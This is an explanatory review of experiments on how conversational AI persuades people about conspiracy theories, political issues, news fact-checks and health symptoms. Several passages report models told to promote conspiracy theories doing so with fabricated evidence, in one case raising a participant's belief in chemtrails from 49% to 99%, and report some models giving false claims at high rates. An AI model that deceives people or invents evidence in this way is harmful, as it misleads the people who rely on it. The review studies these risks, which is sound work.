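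Using undecided people makes the comparison fair because they can move either way, and near the middle of the scale equal shifts up and down reflect about the same weight of evidence. Committed believers have little room to move up the scale and committed sceptics have little room to move down, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

In Study 1, 1,092 participants talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval includes an average advantage for debunking of at most about one point. For someone who started at 55, the shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 for the theory and 1.6 against it.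 Participants therefore gave the misleading case at least as much weight as the correct one, even though the consent form had warned them that the information might not be accurate.

Study 2 used the ordinary version of GPT-4o with 814 participants. GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, and the sizes of these changes again did not differ significantly. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

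Although the average shifts were similar, 16% of the people in Study 1's debunking conversations moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the misleading ones. The misleading AI more often persuaded people that a theory might have something to it, while the debunking AI persuaded a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely. Participants started at about 55 on average, so they had slightly more room to fall than to rise, which may explain part of the difference.

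Participants in Study 1 also liked the misleading AI better. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI, and rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Participants probably preferred the misleading AI because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so it agreed with them while the debunking AI contradicted them. Study 2 produced similar ratings, but the debunking AI was rated higher when the researchers combined all four studies. They do not explain the reversal, so it is too early to say that people generally prefer being misled.

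The new false beliefs were easy to undo, at least immediately. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. The participant with the chemtrail theory went from 99 to 10. This is a best case, because people who arrange a deception outside an experiment seldom reveal it right afterwards, and participants gave their last rating right after the correction.

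### How the number of claims affects persuasion

Much of the evidence on why both sides can persuade comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. They compared people's opinions after the conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

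They also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Some used strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or asking about their views at length before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values and asking about people's views first were both less effective than that basic instruction.

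Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also produced more persuasion (a correlation of 0.76), and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, but other comparisons support it. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

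These figures do not prove that the number of claims is what persuades people, because an instruction to argue with facts also changes a message's length and tone. If the number of claims does matter, newer models may be more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot given the same persuasion instructions made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments.

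Telling the model about the person in advance added less than half a point on average. This is compatible with the idea that conspiracy believers respond when a chatbot answers their own reasons, since a person can state those reasons during the conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But in a newer experiment in *Just the facts*, a single message tailored to the participant's theory reduced belief about as much as a conversation did. A relevant answer may therefore matter more than the back-and-forth.

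### Persuasion and inaccuracy

An automated fact-check rated 81% of the models' 466,769 political claims as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

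False claims may persuade better because the speaker can make up whatever the argument needs. They may instead be a by-product of volume, because a model that has to produce many facts runs short of reliable ones. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly 15 accurate claims instead of 5, and between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. Because both numbers were higher, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy cannot by itself show which kind of claim persuaded people.

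Two further results favour the by-product explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information also did not make it significantly more persuasive, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain stresses that neither this paper nor a related one on voters, published at the same time, claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive in itself.

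### Slowing the AI down to human speed

If LLMs persuade by supplying many claims, they should lose their advantage over people when they have to write as little as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points relative to a non-political chat. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

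Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They made about 50% more claims than before, but their persuasiveness improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

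The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so its effect cannot be attributed to the number of claims alone. Two results suggest that the claims matter most. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The limit also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood.

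People in these conversations were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

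People therefore seem to respond to a large number of relevant claims that they cannot check on the spot, and a speaker can supply these whether or not they are true. This response is reasonable if most of what LLMs tell someone is accurate, because a specific claim from one is then decent evidence. It fails mainly when somebody has set the model to mislead, and trusting AI offers no protection against that. Across the four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users of AI moved less.

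The changes in political opinion also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation is unlikely to do much lasting political harm or good, although nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

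### The case for a truth advantage

People who are sure of a correct answer are harder to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions with two possible answers, half of them about physics. An adviser, usually an LLM, then argued for one of the answers. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the LLM disagreed with the participant and its earlier accuracy could not distort the comparison. The LLM persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

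The truth's advantage depended on how confident people had been, on a scale from 0 (entirely unsure) to 100 (certain). It was about 1 percentage point at a confidence of 50 and about 17 points at 90. Almost all of this increase came from people who were right to begin with. The LLM could talk 82% of them out of the correct answer if their confidence was 50, but only 60% if it was 90. People who were confidently wrong were persuaded by a correct argument nearly as often as people who were wrong but less sure. A natural explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something they can test the argument against.

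This may explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage for debunking. They chose people whose belief was between 25 and 75, which corresponds to a confidence of 50 or less on the other scale, and the truth had almost no advantage in that range. Many people who consult a chatbot are similarly unsure, since they tend to ask about things they do not already know.

The advantage of true answers over false ones also seems to depend on the LLM arguing for them. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. When they got no feedback on whether earlier messages had been right, they switched to a false answer about as often as to a true one (32% and 25%). Among participants who had a conversation instead, the LLM succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Explaining a false answer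 may expose what is wrong with it, as Mercier's view would predict.

The confidence result warrants caution because it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. An LLM may also argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which on these questions is usually the true one, so the truth's advantage might vanish on topics where the model is mistaken. In the one experiment that compared them, the truth's advantage was larger for human persuaders, who often did not know the answer, than for the LLM. Humans succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood, while the LLM succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but if it is real, the truth helps less as persuaders become more skilled.

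Debunking had its clearest advantage over promoting a theory in what people were willing to say publicly. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting a theory had far less effect. Across the four models, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though three of the models had raised belief substantially.

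People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among participants whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. But the posts were imaginary, and someone who believes a false theory without sharing it can still act on it.

Beliefs don't reliably predict action in politics either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), telling models to use information strengthened their effect on attitudes but not on behaviour. Some kinds of information may still change behaviour. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an LLM give people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves, the LLM raised an extra 21 pence from each £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

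### Restricting the AI to true statements

Instructions might stop a model from making false claims, even if listeners cannot filter them out. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues repeated Study 2 with 818 new participants and one change to GPT-4o's instructions. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The table compares the results with those of the first two studies. Claims count as false if they scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check.

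| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when promoting | Belief change when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to be truthful (Study 3) | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the false side's effect by more than half and made no significant difference to the true side's. The researchers recruited each study's participants separately and did not preregister Study 3, whose participants were about ten years younger on average than those in the earlier studies. But debunking worked about as well on them as on the earlier groups, so they do not seem to have been harder to persuade in general.

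The effect of promoting a theory fell for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and it often ended up arguing against it once it began to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but the effect was only 64% as large as in Study 2. These figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points when the model argued for the theory, so weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the overall drop in the effect.

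This result is compatible with the finding that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones in politics if the value of lying depends on the case. Both sides of a policy dispute usually have many true points to make, so inventing more adds little. A false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so limiting its advocate to those facts reduces persuasion more. Across both sides, the model made about as many relevant, checkable claims per conversation in Study 3 (12.0) as in Study 2 (12.6). The number of claims therefore cannot be all that matters, and people do respond to some extent to how well the claims support the conclusion.

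An advocate can also mislead with true statements, for example by listing suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. This is called paltering, and fact-checking each statement separately would not catch it. Belief rose even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 in the third. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the political experiments, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

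Developers can also build the constraint into the model. Study 4 used the standard versions of four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were told to, and raised belief by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but the study shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead, although most of the four did not in early 2026.

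Another option is to disclose the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent makes a chatbot less persuasive on political issues. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken debunking. The two papers cover different topics, and their results don't establish that disclosure weakens bad arguments more than good ones.

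Instructing a model to be truthful works only to the extent that the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. GPT-4o could mostly identify false claims about well-known conspiracy theories, but political claims are harder. In experiments on voters in several countries (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote the commentary, as warning that this can happen even when models are explicitly instructed to remain truthful.

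## AI fact-checks of news headlines and social media posts

An AI fact-check is usually a few lines under a headline or post, whereas a chatbot in a debunking experiment has several minutes to answer one person's reasons for a belief. A hurried reader may take in only the fact-check's verdict. This shorter format is important because social media companies have been moving away from professional fact-checkers and towards volunteers and chatbots.

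Fact-checking is also harder than debunking, because some of the claims being checked are true. Fact-checkers need to raise belief in true claims as well as lower belief in false ones, so researchers judge them by discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones.

### Why a good detector of false headlines did not help

The best-known early study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 published political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose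 whether to see that fact-check, and some saw a fact-check written by people. The researchers had produced the AI fact-checks in early 2023 by asking ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But people who saw its fact-checks were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

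ChatGPT did much worse on the true headlines. It labeled only three of the 20 as true and four as false, and gave no clear answer on the other 13. The table shows how belief changed for each combination of headline and verdict.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant | Small |
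| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant | Small |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 | −2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | −0.9 |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant | Small |

The last column weights each change by the number of headlines. ChatGPT called four true headlines false. These are a fifth of all the true headlines, so the 12.75-point fall in belief in them lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. The two "unsure" verdicts on false headlines add another 0.9 points to the loss. Together these six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points, and the 18 correct verdicts on false headlines had too small an effect to offset them.

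People in the sharing group became 11.1 points more willing to share the three headlines that ChatGPT correctly called true, which raised discernment by 1.7 points. They also became 9.8 points more willing to share the two false headlines it was unsure about, which lowered discernment by 1.0 point. Small changes on the other headlines more than offset the remaining gain, and sharing discernment ended 0.4 points below the control group's.

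The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT was accurate on the false headlines and poor on the true ones, so it did poorly where good fact-checks had the most effect. This comparison does not show that people prefer human fact-checkers to AI ones, because the human fact-checks opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, which ChatGPT often did not provide. The researchers also added the human fact-checks a year later, at the request of the paper's reviewers, and tested them on new participants.

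Participants could have learned more from ChatGPT's verdicts than they did. ChatGPT labelled 90% of false headlines and 20% of true ones false, so a "false" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the headline being false. It gave an "unsure" verdict on 10% of false headlines and 65% of true ones, so "unsure" had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being *true*. Someone who knew this record and initially gave a headline a 50% chance of being true should have lowered that to 18% after a "false" verdict and raised it to 87% after an "unsure" one. Rejecting every headline that ChatGPT labelled false and believing the rest would have given a discernment of 70 points. But participants had no way of knowing the record, and an "unsure" verdict looks uninformative.

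### When people choose whether to look

Giving people a button to open the fact-checks did not improve discernment either. Their discernment was 0.3 points lower than the control group's. People who were rating their belief opened the fact-checks for an average of 21.6 of the 40 headlines. About half of these people opened nearly all the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a handful.

People who chose to open a ChatGPT fact-check that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the fact-check closed. The fact-checks probably did not cause this difference, since people may have opened them for headlines they already believed. When people were randomly assigned to see the fact-checks, which makes the comparison fair, the same verdicts did not significantly raise belief.

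People who opened a fact-check were more willing to share the headline, whatever the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. An optional fact-check may therefore have little effect even on the people who read it.

### What better models have changed

ChatGPT 3.5 answered from its training data and could not look up recent news, which is probably one reason it gave no definite verdict on so many true headlines. Newer systems can search the web. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots based on GPT-5.1, one designed to lean left and the other right. Each searched news outlets that shared its leaning, opened with a verdict and cited sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. The chatbots correctly labelled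 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. In 2023, ChatGPT had correctly labelled 15% of true headlines.

Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated them again. When the chatbot was right, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02, about as much as correct verdicts raised it. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 and 0.27.

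People resisted wrong verdicts somewhat better on false headlines than on true ones, perhaps because the false ones already seemed doubtful, but they did not filter out the chatbots' mistakes. The improvement since 2023 therefore seems to come mostly from more accurate fact-checkers rather than from people using them more skillfully. If the new chatbots had given ChatGPT's old mix of verdicts on true headlines, and people had reacted to each kind of verdict as they did in the first experiment, average trust in true headlines would have fallen by about 0.46 points. With the reactions from the second experiment, it would have risen by 0.08 points, because people there responded differently to "unverifiable" verdicts.

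The design of the experiments favors the chatbots in two ways. The experiments had no comparison group, so part of the change may be a demand effect. The false headlines also came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots could consult, making them an easier test than claims no professional has checked yet. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which good evidence improved models' accuracy much more than extra reasoning did.

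Chatbots can now do well on fairly recent falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports "surprisingly" good results on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Accuracy varies a lot between models. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), on questions about voting in US elections, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% of Grok 4.3's. Some of the other answers were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline.

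### Fact-checks on X

The social media platform X lets users tag a chatbot in a reply and get a public answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, an AI search tool. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

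Other accounts of the paper give different totals. The news site Indicator reported "almost 1.4 million" requests, and also a figure of 447,083, which counts only posts that tagged Grok to check another post. The gap between 1.4 and 1.67 million probably reflects a revision of the paper, because Indicator's article appeared on January 28, 2026, and Rand circulated the abstract with the higher total on February 3. The requests make up 7.6% of interactions in both accounts, so the revision seems to have added conversations to the dataset rather than loosened the definition of a fact-check.

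Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classed a larger share of requests, 17.8%, as attempts to verify something. They sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from spring 2025 and used their own classification, so the two shares are not directly comparable. They also found that Grok's replies typically reached small audiences, and that 76.8% of the users in their sample appeared only once. The real share of one-time users must be lower, because a sample misses many of a frequent user's posts. Still, people who seldom ask, and seldom find out later whether the answer was right, cannot learn how much to trust the answers.

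According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Grok did not always support Republicans' posts, so that does not explain its popularity with them.

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Both bots' rates were significantly lower, but because the professionals often disagreed with each other, a bot that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. Rand reports that Grok 4 matched the professionals' 64% when the researchers used it through xAI's developer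 API. Grok's lower agreement on X may therefore be due more to how the bot was set up there than to the limits of Grok models.

More worryingly, the bots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they both checked. Citing the paper's first version, Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) notes that the bots also rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, had found misleading. Breaking news was a particular weakness at the time, as DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents.

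### The same fact-check with a name on it

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by the two models. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The result for ChatGPT 3.5 was different, most likely because it was less accurate than these two models.

When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact-check, responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. A model's name is no evidence about the headline or post, so the split must come from what people think of Grok. Rand reports that trust in Grok is also highly polarised. This is unsurprising, since xAI has openly designed it to be "not woke", as He and colleagues note, and Musk is a prominent political figure. Perplexity has no comparable public image.

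A Democrat who thinks Grok is lenient towards Republicans should give more weight to its criticism of them and less to its approval. If a neutral fact-checker calls 80% of false posts and 20% of true posts false, both of its verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 4. If a lenient one calls only 50% of Republicans' false posts and 5% of their true posts false, the ratio is only 1.9 when it calls a Republican post true, but 10 when it calls one false. Discounting all of its verdicts makes sense only for someone who thinks it is generally inaccurate.

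Republicans do not seem to object to fact-checks just because they come from AI. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) reports as its main finding that fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with posts, especially when they were described as an AI's work. Hegemann collected responses from 1,450 Republicans for what appears to be the same experiment. A generic AI label may seem neutral to people who would distrust a journalist.

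He and colleagues also found that most participants noticed which way a chatbot leaned politically, but its distance from their own views had no detectable effect on how much their trust in false headlines fell. That distance mattered only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that were themselves politically distant from the participant. Trust in those headlines rose less when the chatbot also seemed distant. These chatbots were new and had no owner in the news, so a political slant alone may provoke less distrust than a well-known brand does.

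### Four weeks with an AI assistant

A fact-check might also teach people to spot other false stories themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone. Each item was a picture with a caption, and an AI had generated the fake ones.

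Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the assistant. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99% of those they began with a right one. The researchers had removed the six items that the assistant got wrong in advance tests, so the results show how much people gain from an assistant that is nearly always right, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

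When participants judged new items without the assistant at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell on fake items but barely changed on real ones. According to the paper, AI help may damage people's own ability to detect misinformation.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. If people had lost the skill, they should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before talking to the assistant. Accuracy at that point fell by 6.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger decline at the end of sessions.

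The sample was so small that a real gain or loss of 5 points would usually go undetected. With 67 people judging four items each, at most 268 answers went into each score. If about 70% are right, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 15.3-point decline is too large to dismiss as chance, but the true decline could be anywhere from about 7 to 24 points.

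The study also had no comparison group that judged the same items without the assistant for four weeks, so the decline could have come from the AI, from boredom, or from harder items in the later sessions. Of the 105 recruits, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks, and they might have responded differently. Accuracy at the start of sessions did not clearly improve, which gives good reason to doubt that these conversations teach people much. The study provides only weak evidence that the conversations do harm.

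### Chatbots compared with web search

Most of these experiments compare AI fact-checks with no help, but in practice the alternative is often a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared conversational AI with internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 UK general election and estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

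In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each then researched two of these topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) or with a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a control.

Researching the statements increased belief in true ones and lowered belief in false ones. The effects were nearly the same with either tool. The estimated effect of research on discernment was 0.26, and the extra effect of using a chatbot was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 minutes for users of the other tool.

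The interval rules out chatbots being far worse than search but is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. Luettgau and colleagues point out that it contains the whole range of effects they had defined in advance as negligible, whereas the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to fit inside that range. So the trial found no difference between chatbots and search, but it does not quite prove that they are equally good.

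In a second trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support the user's existing views did not noticeably change what people learned. Persuasive instructions mattered much more in the experiments on political opinions, but those measured opinions on contested policies, while this trial measured belief in factual statements that participants had set out to research.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in the United States. In two national experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people without internet access and about as much as people who used Google. Since these studies, many chatbots have started searching the web, and many search engines have started putting an AI-written summary above their results, so the comparison is increasingly between two AI products.

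### Verdicts and conversations

A person who reads just the word "false" can judge only the source, so how much they change their mind should depend almost entirely on how much they trust it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers had an advantage over false ones in conversations but not in bare messages without feedback, probably because a conversation also gives people reasons they can check. Reasons therefore provide some protection against a source's mistakes, and they give readers who distrust the source grounds to change their minds.

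People's trust in an AI still affects how much it persuades them in conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a short message calling it biased against their party. Politicians and commentators could therefore weaken accurate AI corrections by calling the AI biased, even if they don't dispute the facts.

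Verdicts can also influence people who distrust fact-checkers. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which professional fact-checkers' warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25%, and by more than 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Party loyalty may have a larger effect on which fact-checker people consult. In a study by He and colleagues that let participants choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

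This sorting does little harm as long as both sides' chatbots are accurate, and it may even help by giving each side a source it will listen to. But Rand warns of "different political tribes, different AI referees", and Grok and Perplexity already contradicted each other on about one in seven of the posts they both checked. On those posts, a Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity could each follow a source they have good reason to trust and end up further apart.

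## Health questions put to chatbots by the public

A headline given to an AI system for checking already states the claim, but a person asking about a bad headache has to decide which details to mention. Even a chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can give poor advice if the message leaves out an important detail. The stakes are large because about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI estimate cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

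### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. The Oxford-led team released a preprint in 2025 and published the paper in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that someone might notice at home. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action, and name the conditions they based that choice on. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such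 as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the LLMs the full text of a scenario, the LLMs on average named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a condition correctly. If 34.5% of LLM users named one correctly, about 48% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

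In the UK trial on political facts, chatbots and search engines worked about equally well. Participants in that trial had a list of statements to look up, so they did not have to decide what to ask.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The LLMs scored roughly 60 points higher than their users. Averaged across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, so about 26 of those points were lost because the LLM never mentioned one. At least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

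Missing details probably explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the LLM needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the LLM asked. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the LLM's replies could be.

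The LLMs made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the message that got the right advice, in which the participant called the headache the worst ever and said it had come on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the New York Times, where the article first appeared. A doctor who heard about a severe headache would have asked how quickly it started.

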